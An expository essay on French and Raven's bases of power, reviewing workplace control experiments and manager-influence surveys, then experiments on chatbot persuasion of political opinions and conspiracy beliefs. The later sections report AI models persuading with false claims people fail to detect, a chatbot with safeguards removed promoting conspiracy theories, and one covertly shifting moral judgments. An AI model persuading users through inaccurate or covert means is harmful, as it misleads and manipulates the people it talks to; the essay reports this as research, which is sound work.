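A field study by Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and Taylor (2002), cited by Ploner and colleagues, found a similar mixture of people among employees. When their employer monitored them less, a significant fraction took advantage of it, but a sizable fraction did not.

French and Raven would say that the employees who slackened had been working under coercive or reward power, and the others for reasons that don't require surveillance. The finding fits that account, but it also fits the simpler idea that some people are more conscientious than others. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know beforehand why each employee was working hard, and then check whether those reasons predicted who slackened.

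The relationship between the two sides may also change how people react to control. In the game, the players were strangers who met once and never learned each other's names. Ploner and colleagues cite psychological research in which the job and the atmosphere at work strongly affected how employees responded to control. People tend to expect control from a distant employer and more autonomy from a close one, so a manager who starts checking up on a team she knows well might provoke more resentment than the game suggests. The game also can't show how months of monitoring affect people's stress or their willingness to break rules.

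### Answers that cost nothing

After the game, the participants in Jena and Trento filled in the questionnaire that Falk and Kosfeld had used. It described five situations at work and asked people how motivated they would be. In one version of each situation the employer trusted the employee, and in the other he controlled her. Each participant saw only one version.

Their answers matched the original study. In every situation, people who read about a controlling employer said they would be less motivated than people who read about a trusting one. But control had done little or no overall damage when the same participants played for money a few minutes earlier.

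To find out whether the money explained the gap, Ploner and colleagues had another 228 students in Jena play for imaginary money and paid each of them 10 euros whatever they decided. With a minimum of 5, the average gift fell from 21.4 units when agents were free to 16.8 when the principal imposed the minimum. With a minimum of 10, it fell from 27.8 to 20.6. Control now clearly left the principal worse off, as it had in Zurich.

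Agents playing for imaginary money gave more than those in the first Jena sample whether or not they were controlled, but the difference was largest when they were not. In the version with a minimum of 10, agents who were left free gave twice as much as in the game for real money (27.8 units against 13.8), while those who had the minimum imposed on them gave only 40% more. People may therefore have overestimated how well they would treat somebody who trusted them, more than they overestimated how much they would resent control.

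This can't explain the original result, because Falk and Kosfeld's participants played for real money. It does suggest that a survey could show a large benefit from trust, or a large harm from control, when the effect on behavior is small. An employee loses nothing by telling a researcher that she would work harder if her manager stopped checking on her, but actually working harder would take effort.

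The questionnaire and the game also measured different things. Someone can feel less motivated by a controlling employer and still do the same amount of work, because she needs the job or was already doing only the minimum. Her answer would accurately describe how she feels, but a researcher would be wrong to treat it as a forecast of what she will do.

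## Surveys of managers and employees

Surveys can cover employees who have worked for the same manager for years, the kind of relationship that many of French and Raven's predictions concern. But the manager is still there and may still be watching. Surveys also rely on what people report, and in the game about control, people's reports were a poor guide to what they did.

Some surveys ask employees what power a manager has, and others ask what he does to get his way. Mullaney (2011), in *Leader Influence Behavior from the Target's Perspective*, traces research on these influence tactics to 1980, when Kipnis and colleagues asked 165 graduate business students to describe times they had influenced somebody at work. The answers contained 370 tactics, which the researchers eventually reduced to eight. Yukl and Falbe later drew up a list of nine that many other surveys have used.

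### What happened after each tactic

In *Consequences for Managers of Using Single Influence Tactics and Combinations of Tactics*, Falbe and Yukl (1992) analyzed influence incidents from the target's point of view and classified the outcomes as commitment, compliance or resistance. A committed target agrees with the request and works at it with enthusiasm and initiative. A compliant target goes along without necessarily wanting to. A resistant target refuses, argues, delays or tries to get the request withdrawn.

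The percentages below come from a summary of their results in the textbook chapter *What is Influence?*, published by Open Education Alberta. The second column adds the base of power each tactic most resembles, though the matches are rough.

| Tactic | Nearest base | Resistance | Compliance | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspirational appeal (to the target's values or emotions) | None | 0% | 10% | 90% |
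| Consultation (asking the target to help plan the change) | None | 18% | 27% | 55% |
| Exchange (offering something in return) | Reward | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| Personal appeal (asking out of friendship) | Referent | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| Ingratiation (praise or flattery) | Reward, in its personal form | 41% | 28% | 31% |
| Rational persuasion (arguments and facts) | Informational | 47% | 30% | 23% |
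| Pressure (demands, threats, frequent checking) | Coercive | 56% | 41% | 3% |
| Coalition (enlisting other people's support) | None | 53% | 44% | 3% |
| Legitimating (showing a right to ask) | Legitimate | 44% | 56% | 0% |

Pressure did as badly as French and Raven would expect of coercion. But rational persuasion, which should produce the most independent kind of change, met resistance almost half the time. This is consistent with the theory, which concerns the quality of the change in people who go along, not how many do. Among targets who went along, 43% were committed after rational persuasion (23 out of 53), compared with 7% after pressure (3 out of 44).

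Exchange is harder to reconcile with the theory. Reward power is supposed to produce little agreement, yet 56% of the targets who accepted an exchange were committed (42 out of 75). The figure may be a copying error, since the textbook gives identical percentages for exchange and personal appeals. It may also reflect what people bargain over. For example, a nurse who swaps a Friday shift for a Monday one may be happy with the deal.

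Legitimating tactics produced no commitment. This is only weak evidence against legitimate power, because the three categories (commitment, compliance and resistance) have no separate place for someone who obeys from duty. Such an employee might follow a rule when nobody is around, as French and Raven predict, but feel no enthusiasm for it. A researcher would then classify her response as compliance, the same as that of an employee who obeys from fear.

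The most successful tactics, inspirational appeals and consultation, each made up only 2% of the incidents. Their outcome percentages are consistent with totals of 10 and 11 incidents, respectively. Managers may also save appeals to people's values for requests that people are likely to welcome.

### Managers' habits and employees' commitment

In other surveys, employees rate how often their manager uses each tactic and how committed they are to doing what the manager asks. Mullaney brought together three samples: physicians describing hospital managers, Spanish police officers describing their superiors, and MBA students with full-time jobs describing their bosses. The table gives the correlation between each tactic and commitment.

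| Tactic | Physicians (125) | Police (125 or 140) | MBA students (70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Consultation | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Inspirational appeal | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Ingratiation | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Exchange | 0.22 | 0.20 | −0.01 |
| Personal appeal | 0.18 | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Coalition | 0.24 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Legitimating | 0.19 | −0.08 | 0.00 |
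| Pressure | 0.20 | −0.26 | −0.15 |

(Mullaney gives two different sizes for the police sample.)

Rational persuasion does much better in these surveys than in the incidents, but the two kinds of study compare different things. The incidents show how people responded to one request, while the survey correlations compare managers who often give reasons with managers who seldom do. An employee may resist half of her manager's arguments and still be more committed than a colleague whose manager never explains anything.

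The hospital managers' use of pressure probably didn't increase their physicians' commitment, although the two were associated. Managers who pressed their physicians more also tended to reason with them more (a correlation of 0.32), and once Mullaney allowed for the gentler tactics, the harsher ones had almost no relationship with commitment. Physicians' resistance was correlated with pressure (0.28) and legitimating tactics (0.26), but hardly at all with rational persuasion (0.06).

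*How do I get my way?* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2017) combined a larger set of studies, with 49 samples and 8,987 people, and found a similar pattern. Six tactics, including rational persuasion, consultation, inspirational appeals and ingratiation, were associated with better results at work and better relationships. Pressure was associated with worse results and relationships. Exchange and legitimating tactics, the nearest to reward and legitimate power, were in neither group. Rational persuasion was the only tactic positively associated with outcomes in every type of study compared, whether people were influencing a boss or a subordinate.

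None of these surveys measured private acceptance in the way an experiment can. The MBA students' commitment score, for example, combined two questions. One asked about complete commitment, but an employee who always gives in to threats could truthfully answer "very often" to the other, "How often did the person successfully influence you to do something?"

Rational persuasion had almost no relationship with compliance in the hospital (−0.06) but a positive one among the police (0.32). The police sample's questionnaire had several questions about compliance, while the physicians answered only one, so the two compliance scores may not measure the same thing.

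### Hard and soft influence

Researchers often call tactics hard if they leave the target little freedom to refuse, and soft if they leave more. They agree that pressure, coalitions and legitimating tactics are hard, but have disagreed about exchange. Some studies class it as hard, some as soft, and others put it in a third group with rational persuasion.

Mullaney tested several such groupings on 16 sets of employees' reports about their managers, 1,774 people in all. Dividing the nine tactics into three hard and six soft ones described the data better than treating them as one group, though it narrowly missed one of the thesis's standards for an acceptable fit. The two groups had a correlation of 0.72, so employees who said their managers used hard tactics a lot usually said the same about soft tactics.

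The same division, applied to the bases of power, groups them differently than French and Raven did. They expected reward and coercive power to need surveillance and legitimate power to work without it. If freedom to refuse matters most, reward power is soft, because the target can turn an offer down, and legitimate power belongs with coercive power.

The figures on commitment fit the division by freedom better than they fit French and Raven's. Legitimating tactics had much the same results as pressure, and exchange did at least as well as either. But this doesn't refute French and Raven, because their division concerns what people do when nobody is watching.

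### Ranking the bases

A survey can also ask about power directly. The simplest method would be to give employees five statements, such as "he knows more than I do" and "he can punish me," and ask them to rank these as reasons for doing what their manager wants. Ranking forces people to choose, but moving one reason up moves another down, so some negative correlation between the reasons is built into the results.

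The ranks from 1 to 5 always add up to 15. An employee who moves one base up therefore has to move another down. Suppose there are *k* bases, the scores for each vary by the same amount *V* (their variance), and the average correlation between two bases is *r*. The variance of the total is the sum of the separate variances and of the covariances between them. Since the total is the same for everyone, its variance is zero:

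*kV + k(k − 1)rV = 0*

*r = −1 ÷ (k − 1)*

If a questionnaire gives everybody the same total score across the five bases, the average correlation between the bases must be −1 ÷ 4, or −0.25, according to Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2012) in *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires*. A researcher might conclude that managers with more of one kind of power tend to have less of the others, even though any set of answers would have given the same average.

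Ranking the five bases of power distorts their correlations with outcomes. If the scores vary equally, their correlations with any other measure, such as job satisfaction, must add up to zero. Suppose expert and referent power each have a correlation of 0.30 with satisfaction. The correlations for reward, coercive and legitimate power must then total −0.60, an average of −0.20 each. These three would seem to make employees less satisfied, even if they have no effect.

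Rankings also don't show how much power a manager has. An employee who thinks her manager is brilliant, fair and generous, and who would never want to cross him, could give the same ranking as a colleague who can hardly think of a reason to listen to him.

Mullaney's data show how much the format matters. Employees assessed each tactic separately, and the 36 correlations between the nine tactics average about 0.38. If employees had ranked the tactics instead, and each tactic's ranks had varied equally, the average would have been −0.125. *It's All Relative* compared the two formats for personality tests in 49 samples and also found meaningfully lower correlations between traits when people had to choose between statements, although the size of the effect varied a good deal.

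Separate ratings have faults too. An employee who thinks well of her manager may rate him highly on everything, which raises the correlations. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares defend forced choices for this reason, and blame the problem with them on how researchers score them. They treat a ranking as a series of comparisons between pairs of statements, and use a statistical model to estimate how strongly each person holds each view. This would let a researcher keep the rankings without forcing each person's scores to add up to the same total.

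Asking several questions about each base also improves a survey because it reduces random error. If half of the variation in answers to a single question is random, a true correlation of 0.60 with a perfectly measured outcome will appear as only about 0.42 (0.60 × √0.5). The hospital survey used 14 questions to measure seven kinds of managerial power, adding information and charisma to French and Raven's original five. Its author adapted the questions from scales used by Schriesheim and Hinkin and by Yukl and Falbe. But the survey used only one question each for commitment, compliance and resistance, so random error could still have hidden some of the relationships.

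### Resistance may come first

Even with better questions, a survey would not show what causes employees to comply. Suppose a manager explains a new schedule to 100 employees and 70 accept it. He then threatens the other 30, and 12 give in. Explanation worked 70% of the time and threats 40%, but he threatened only the people whom explanation had failed to persuade. Threats could therefore look less effective in a survey even if they worked better than explanation on any given person.

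Two studies suggest that employees' rule-breaking can lead supervisors to mistreat them. Lian, Ferris and colleagues (2014), in *Blame it on the supervisor or the subordinate?*, measured abusive supervision and employees' rule-breaking twice, 20 months apart. Employees who broke more rules at the start experienced more abuse later, but those who experienced more abuse at the start did not go on to break more rules. The Association for Psychological Science's *Abusive Supervision* gives the number of responses as 150, which is rather few for detecting a modest effect. In the second study, with a gap of six months, the influence ran both ways, though abuse led to more rule-breaking only among employees who had little self-control and wanted to quit.

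Kim, Cohen and Panter (2023), in *Workplace Mistreatment and Employee Deviance*, surveyed more than a thousand American workers 12 times. Mistreatment by supervisors and colleagues predicted worse behavior by workers a week later, and worse behavior predicted more mistreatment. The cycle neither strengthened nor weakened over the 12 weeks. If mistreatment and bad behavior can lead to each other within a week, a survey that asks about the past year is unlikely to show which came first.

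These studies concern abuse, but a manager can use coercive power without being abusive, for example by issuing a formal warning. They also can't rule out other causes, since a badly run department might produce both bullying and theft.

A manager's other kinds of power may also explain why pressure is associated with low commitment. Open Education Alberta reports that managers with low referent power use pressure more often than those with higher referent power. Employees who dislike their manager may work with less commitment whatever tactics he uses, and he may turn to threats because nothing else has worked. In that case, the pressure would not have caused the low commitment.

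Surveys of current staff could also understate the harm coercion does. French and Raven expected people to leave someone who threatens them, and these surveys miss employees who have already quit.

### One person answering every question

In many surveys, the same employee describes both her manager's behavior and her own commitment. If she is generally fed up, she may answer both sets of questions negatively. Researchers call such distortions common method bias, meaning that part of the measured relationship between behavior and commitment comes from how they collected the data.

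Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues (2023), in *Common Method Bias*, summarize seven analyses of where the variation in such measures comes from. On average, 41% came from whatever the researchers wanted to measure, 24% from the method and 33% from random error. If these sources are independent, and two measures both match the averages, the correlation between them should be roughly:

*observed correlation = 0.41 × true correlation + 0.24 × correlation between the method effects*

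If a manager's expertise had no effect on commitment, but an employee's mood affected her answers about both in exactly the same way, the observed correlation would be 0.24. If the true correlation were 0.60 and the method effects were unrelated, it would be 0.25. Using one questionnaire can therefore create an apparent relationship or hide a strong one, and most of the correlations for exchange and legitimating tactics in the three samples are small enough for either to have happened.

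*Method Variance in Organizational Research: Truth or Urban Legend?* (2006) argues that researchers exaggerate this problem, and that measuring two variables with the same method does not automatically inflate their correlation. Mullaney's three samples support that to some extent. If people tended to give high answers to everything, all nine tactics would have correlated with commitment, but some did not among the police and the students.

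Employees' general opinion of their manager is harder to rule out as an explanation. Those who like him may remember his explanations and forget his threats, while those who dislike him do the reverse. This bias would produce much the same pattern as a real difference between the tactics. To reduce it, the MBA students were asked about their manager's tactics two or three weeks before they were asked about the quality of their relationship with him. The delay may reduce the effect of a passing mood, but not that of a settled opinion, and the estimated correlation between soft influence and a good relationship was still 0.84.

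### Two accounts of the same relationship

Employees may also prefer to think they obeyed for good reasons. "He convinced me" is a more comfortable explanation than "I was afraid of him," and it suggests the employee made up her own mind.

Mullaney describes several studies that compared influencers' accounts with their targets' accounts. In one, influencers tended to say they used strong tactics, such as assertiveness and sanctions, to get people to do their jobs. Targets were more likely to describe weaker tactics that depended on the target's cooperation, and to say that the influencer had wanted their help. In another, influencers reported using five of six tactics more often than their targets noticed.

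Blickle found that influencers' and targets' reports correlated at only 0.18 for rational persuasion and 0.17 for pressure, so either side's answers would account for about 3% of the variation in the other's. People gave similar answers when Blickle asked them again, which suggests that the two sides had stable but different views of the same relationship rather than that they answered carelessly.

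Besides self-flattery, the gap could arise because an employee who already agreed with her manager did not notice any influence, or because a manager exaggerated how forceful he was. Whichever explanation is right, employees' survey answers attributing their obedience to a manager's expertise are weak evidence that the expertise caused it.

### Designs that would separate the explanations

Researchers can reduce common method bias by using different sources. They could ask managers about their tactics and employees about their reasons for complying, and use company records to measure how much work got done. Emails would often show whether a threat came before or after a refusal. Frequent surveys, such as weekly ones, can help establish the order of events, but they can't rule out unmeasured causes.

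An experiment in a real workplace could do that. Suppose a hospital wants nurses to record every patient's weight and randomly divides 80 wards into four groups:

- **Information:** the manager explains how the records prevent dosing errors.
- **Expertise:** he gives no reasons and asks the nurses to trust his judgment.
- **Reward:** he offers an afternoon off for a complete set of records.
- **Coercion:** he says that he will check the records and discipline anyone who leaves gaps.

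Because nurses are randomly assigned to receive threats, their earlier resistance can't explain the result. The hospital would count the completed records itself, so the nurses' opinion of their manager could affect the result only by changing what they did, and any flattering accounts they gave of their motives would not affect it.

After two months, the managers would announce that the checks and rewards had ended, while the hospital kept counting. French and Raven predict that recording would fall in the reward and coercion wards and continue in the other two. The nurses would then learn that their manager had no training in drug doses. Recording should now fall in the expertise wards, unless it no longer depended on the manager. It should continue in the information wards, as long as the nurses had accepted the explanation on its merits and not on his word.

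## Experiments on AI persuasion as a test of informational power

The hospital experiment would be hard to run, because a manager who is supposed to give only reasons still has his rank, his reputation and his control of the rota. An AI chatbot has fewer of these other sources of power. Someone who chats with one for ten minutes in an online survey has nothing to fear from it, owes it no obedience and is unlikely to want to resemble it. Researchers can instruct it to give or withhold reasons, and it can hold thousands of conversations. It has no contact with participants after their conversations end.

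That leaves mostly informational power, whose effects should outlast the conversation, and expert power, whose effects should last only while people still think the chatbot knows better.

### A chatbot against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. The AI persuaders were large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to write replies by training on vast amounts of text.

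In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human or AI, so the AI couldn't gain authority from being labeled as one, although some participants may have guessed what it was.

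The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, were given paid time to research them and earned bonuses for doing well.

| Persuader | Effect on attitudes, compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
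| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about 1 point, which could easily be due to chance.

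Limiting the AI to roughly human length and speed made much more difference. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The restriction also cut the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but only about 7 points lower for how well it had understood them. Judging by these ratings, the restriction mainly made the AI less informative.

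Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' average by 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies an increase from about 3 per conversation to between 4 and 5. The restricted AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

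In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The sums are small, but participants had to give up money to donate, which agreeing with a survey statement doesn't require.

### How much of the change lasted

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments re-rated the policies they had discussed 5 to 10 months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The combined effect of the debaters and less skilled human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect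 on a new donation four and a half months later.

Other experiments had shorter follow-ups. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which AI discussed political issues with a total of 76,977 British adults. The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after a month.

Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, studied 375 people who believed psychological myths, such as the idea that we use only 10% of our brains. Some discussed the myth they believed most strongly with an AI, some read a textbook-style passage about it, and the rest chatted with an AI about something else.

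In Teng, Zhong and colleagues' *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot tried to change how 53 young adults in Hong Kong judged the immorality of certain acts, without telling them it was doing so.

| What people changed their minds about | Time since the conversation | Share of the AI's effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Moral judgments | 2 weeks | All of it |
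| Political issues (2025 experiments) | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Psychological myths | 2 months | About 55% |
| Political issues (2026 experiments) | 5–10 months | 14% |

The result for moral judgments is the least certain. Only 47 people returned, and the chatbot always pushed toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation.

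The figure for myths may understate how much of the change lasted. Among people who completed every follow-up, belief in the myth fell from 91 to 52 after the AI discussion and was 57 two months later. The effect shrank partly because belief also fell in the comparison group, from 85 to 75.

A fading persuasive effect doesn't by itself contradict French and Raven, because people can forget information even if they never depended on its source. Someone who supported a policy because of a statistic may have forgotten the statistic ten months later, and will probably have heard opposing arguments by then. If she supported the policy because her conversation partner seemed knowledgeable, she may have forgotten that too.

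Reminders could help separate these explanations, as they did in research on the sleeper effect. At the follow-up, researchers could show some people the arguments they had heard and remind others only that a well-informed partner had favored the policy. If only the arguments restored the change, people had probably relied on reasons that they later forgot. If the reminder about the partner worked equally well, expert power would be the better explanation.

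The comparison with human persuaders is weaker evidence. The AI's influence kept at least as large a share of its effect as the debaters' and canvassers' did (14% against 5%), although the remaining human effect was too small to measure well. The AI's influence should have faded faster if its long, rapid messages left people little time to think of objections, because opinions adopted without much thought tend to fade faster.

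### Taking away one cause at a time

Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with an AI made people less confident in conspiracy theories they believed, and that the effect was about as large two months later. This suggests that some AI persuasion lasts much longer than the political experiments imply. Changes in political opinion may fade faster because these opinions depend partly on values, and because people keep hearing about politics. Someone who stops believing that the Moon landing was faked may never hear another argument for it.

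Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tried to find out why the conversations work. Their two experiments had 2,193 American participants, each of whom described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why. The AI then tried to talk them out of it. In the first experiment, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (0–100 scale) |
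|---|---|
| Original version, with facts and arguments | 10.9 points |
| AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants know it will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants think of it as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI tries to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Two other versions changed how the researchers measured belief, and made no clear difference.

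Removing the facts and arguments was the only change that substantially weakened the effect. In that version the AI still said the theory was false, but used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling instead. For example, it might ask someone who thought the 9/11 attacks were an inside job to consider the victims and first responders. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

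Having an AI tell people they are wrong without giving reasons is close to a test of expert power, because many people regard the AI as knowledgeable. When the AI did this, participants' belief fell about a third as much as when it gave reasons. Some of that fall may have had nothing to do with the AI's opinion, since belief fell by 1.4 points in the second experiment among people who had only chatted about an unrelated subject.

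But it wasn't a strong test, because the AI did little to claim expertise, whereas a doctor who says "trust me" has qualifications to support the request. The instruction to avoid facts also stopped the AI from citing reputable sources and telling people what most experts think. In the ordinary conversations, belief fell further when the AI did more of this, and the association was not significantly weaker than the one for evidence and logical rebuttal. Telling somebody that nearly all engineers reject a theory gives her a fact, but it also relies on her trust in engineers. The version without facts therefore removed expert power along with informational power.

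The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, so the other features may still have smaller effects. The short replies had half as many words as the original ones and about a third fewer claims, yet they worked at least as well, which fits poorly with the idea that AI persuades by quantity. One relevant fact may persuade more than several irrelevant ones, especially when the person has just explained why she believes the theory.

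### The same information without the conversation

If information persuades because of its content, it should also persuade as written text, without a conversation. In their second experiment, Costello and colleagues gave some people a single message about their conspiracy theory instead of a conversation. Belief fell by 11.8 points after the message and 14.6 after the conversation. After adjusting for the small fall in the control group and differences in initial belief, the message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect.

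In the other studies, too, reading a fixed text had most of the effect of a conversation. Corbett and Tangen's textbook passage had about 73% of the effect of discussing the myth with an AI. In the 2025 political experiments, a 200-word message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

Most of the effect therefore didn't require a conversation partner. The rest could still be informational power, since someone who can raise an objection may get an answer that wasn't in the leaflet.

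The AI's estimated advantage over the textbook changed little, from 9.8 points right afterward to 8.1 at two months. Corbett and Tangen concluded that the two had converged by then because the difference was no longer statistically significant, but the study was too small to show whether they had converged or the AI had kept most of its advantage.

### Who people think they are talking to

Expert power should work best on people who trust the expert. Costello and colleagues combined data from their second experiment and the two from 2024, for a total of 2,594 participants, all of whom had rated their trust in AI technologies such as ChatGPT beforehand. For each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale, the AI reduced belief by about 2 points more. But it still reduced belief by 10.7 points among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average.

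Those people could have been responding to the facts, which would be informational power. They could also have come to trust this particular AI during the conversation. Someone who is wary of chatbots in general may still decide that the one she is talking to knows a great deal about the Kennedy assassination.

Another approach keeps the AI's instructions the same and changes what people think it is. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had an AI argue against conspiracy theories and other dubious beliefs held by 955 people. Some participants thought they were talking to an AI and others to an "expert," but this made no detectable difference.

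This supports the idea that content matters more than the source, but both sources were respectable, so it doesn't show that the same content would persuade people if it came from a disreputable one. The description was also only partly convincing. Among participants told they were talking to an expert, 45% clearly referred to a human in their comments, and 21% suspected an AI.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, got a different result with conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Belief fell by about 7 points when people knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. In both cases they were talking to an AI with the same instructions. Ballot and colleagues had expected the AI label to produce the larger drop.

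If people had judged the arguments only on their content, the label shouldn't have mattered. Participants saw the supposed humans as more neutral, which may have made them seem more honest, and expert power depends on perceived honesty as well as perceived knowledge. Perceived knowledge probably doesn't explain the label's effect, since few people would expect a communication student to know more about a virus than an AI does.

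The difference may be exaggerated because Ballot and colleagues left out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. Those people may also have been suspicious of the arguments.

A sharper test is to give people a reason to distrust the source. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that an AI is less persuasive when people think it is biased. The stronger of its two treatments also lowered people's ratings of how persuasive the AI had been (d = −0.31). But suspicious people may read less carefully or spend the conversation thinking of objections. The facts would then have less chance to persuade them, and the result would look like a loss of expert power alone, even if informational power had weakened too.

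### Claims that people did not check

Most people who talk to an AI about immigration or tax can follow its argument but can't check its figures during the conversation.

People also seem to be poor at noticing when the figures are wrong. In the 2026 political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to check persuaders' claims against the web. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups, while the total number of claims accounted for 89%. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with whether people felt that their partner had "lied or made things up" (r = 0.05). False claims were also as closely associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

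The 2025 experiments suggest that efforts to make an AI more persuasive can make it less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each AI one of eight sets of instructions, and the most effective was to concentrate on facts and evidence. This instruction was 27% more persuasive than asking the AI to be as persuasive as it could. But it also reduced the share of accurate claims made by one version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, from 78% to 62%.

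However, after controlling for the total number of claims, the researchers found no evidence that an AI was more persuasive when more of its claims were false. Telling one AI to make up information also didn't significantly change its persuasiveness, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to each choose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false.

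| Version of GPT-4o | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | belief rose 13.6 points | belief fell 12.1 points |
| Standard | rose 11.9 | fell 12.9 |
| Standard, with instructions to use only accurate claims | rose 4.6 | fell 11.0 |

In the first version, about 27% of the AI's claims for the theories were false, compared with 12% of its claims against them. Participants still rated its arguments for the theories as stronger and said they had learned more from them.

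Restricting the AI to accurate claims greatly reduced its ability to promote the theories, partly because in about 15% of those conversations it didn't try to and often argued against the theory instead. When it did argue for the theory, it was still less persuasive than without the restriction. The truth therefore gave an advantage to arguments against the false theories, even though people could not reliably recognize what was true, because fewer true claims supported those theories.

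True claims could still mislead. With safeguards removed, belief rose by nearly 11 points even in the quarter of conversations where the AI's claims were most accurate. An AI can select real facts that look suspicious and omit the ordinary explanation for them.

In a further experiment with newer models, Costello and colleagues also asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. Three of the four models raised belief by 16 to 23 points when they argued for the theory, while the fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories. Yet the proportion of people who said they would share a post supporting their theory rose by at most 9 percentage points, and none of these increases was clearly significant. This pattern is the opposite of public compliance. The posts were only an exercise, but they suggest that researchers who looked only at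 public statements could miss a change in belief.

### Two readings of the same result

AI persuasion may be mainly informational power. In *Just the Facts*, facts and arguments produced most of the persuasion, and the AI's opinion had little effect without them. People who distrusted AI also changed their minds, and much of the effect remained when a written message replaced the conversation. Many of the claims were false, but that doesn't rule out informational power, since people can accept a false claim for its content.

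Alternatively, the AI may persuade people by reciting facts that make it seem expert. A partner who makes 37 claims in 15 minutes seems to know the subject, whether or not the claims are true. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why making more claims persuades more people. Each claim might add a little to the case, a longer list might be more likely to include the one fact that matters to a particular person, or people might treat the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. The first two are compatible with informational power, but the third is closer to expert power because people are judging the speaker's command of the subject rather than the facts.

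The readings also differ on whether a better argument or evidence that the AI is unreliable should undo the change. Costello and colleagues tried to undo it after an AI with its safeguards removed had argued for a conspiracy theory. They told people that the AI had misled them, and a second AI rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. But the correction both discredited the source and answered its claims, so either reading can explain why it worked.

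AI persuasion probably relies on both informational and expert power. When an AI tells someone that thousands of people would have had to keep a faked Moon landing secret for more than 50 years, she can judge how plausible that is. When it says that the steel in the World Trade Center reached 1,000°C, she has to take its word for the temperature. Costello and colleagues classified the claims in their conversations and found far more of the second kind. Specific factual claims made up 47% of the total in the first experiment and logical inferences only 4%. In the second experiment, which used a newer model, the figures were 37% and 16%. An AI could therefore have a great deal of expert power over people who believe they are only responding to the facts.

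### An experiment that would separate them

To find out how much of the change depends on the AI's word, researchers would have to discredit the AI after it had persuaded people, without contradicting anything it had told them. Suppose they recruit people who believe that we use only 10% of our brains and divide them at random into three groups:

- **Verdict only:** the AI says that it knows the research well and that the belief is false, but gives no reasons.
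- **Unchecked facts:** it explains the evidence, using facts that the researchers have already confirmed.
- **Checked facts:** it gives the same explanation, and participants then look up each fact in sources they choose themselves.

Everyone rates the belief again. The researchers then tell half of each group that more than a third of this AI's claims in similar conversations were inaccurate, which would be true of the version of GPT-4o whose accuracy fell to 62%. They don't say whether any particular claim was false, and they ask for a final rating.

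| Group | If people accept the facts for their content | If people take the facts on the AI's word |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Belief in the myth returns | Belief in the myth returns |
| Unchecked facts | The change lasts | Belief in the myth returns |
| Checked facts | The change lasts | The change lasts |

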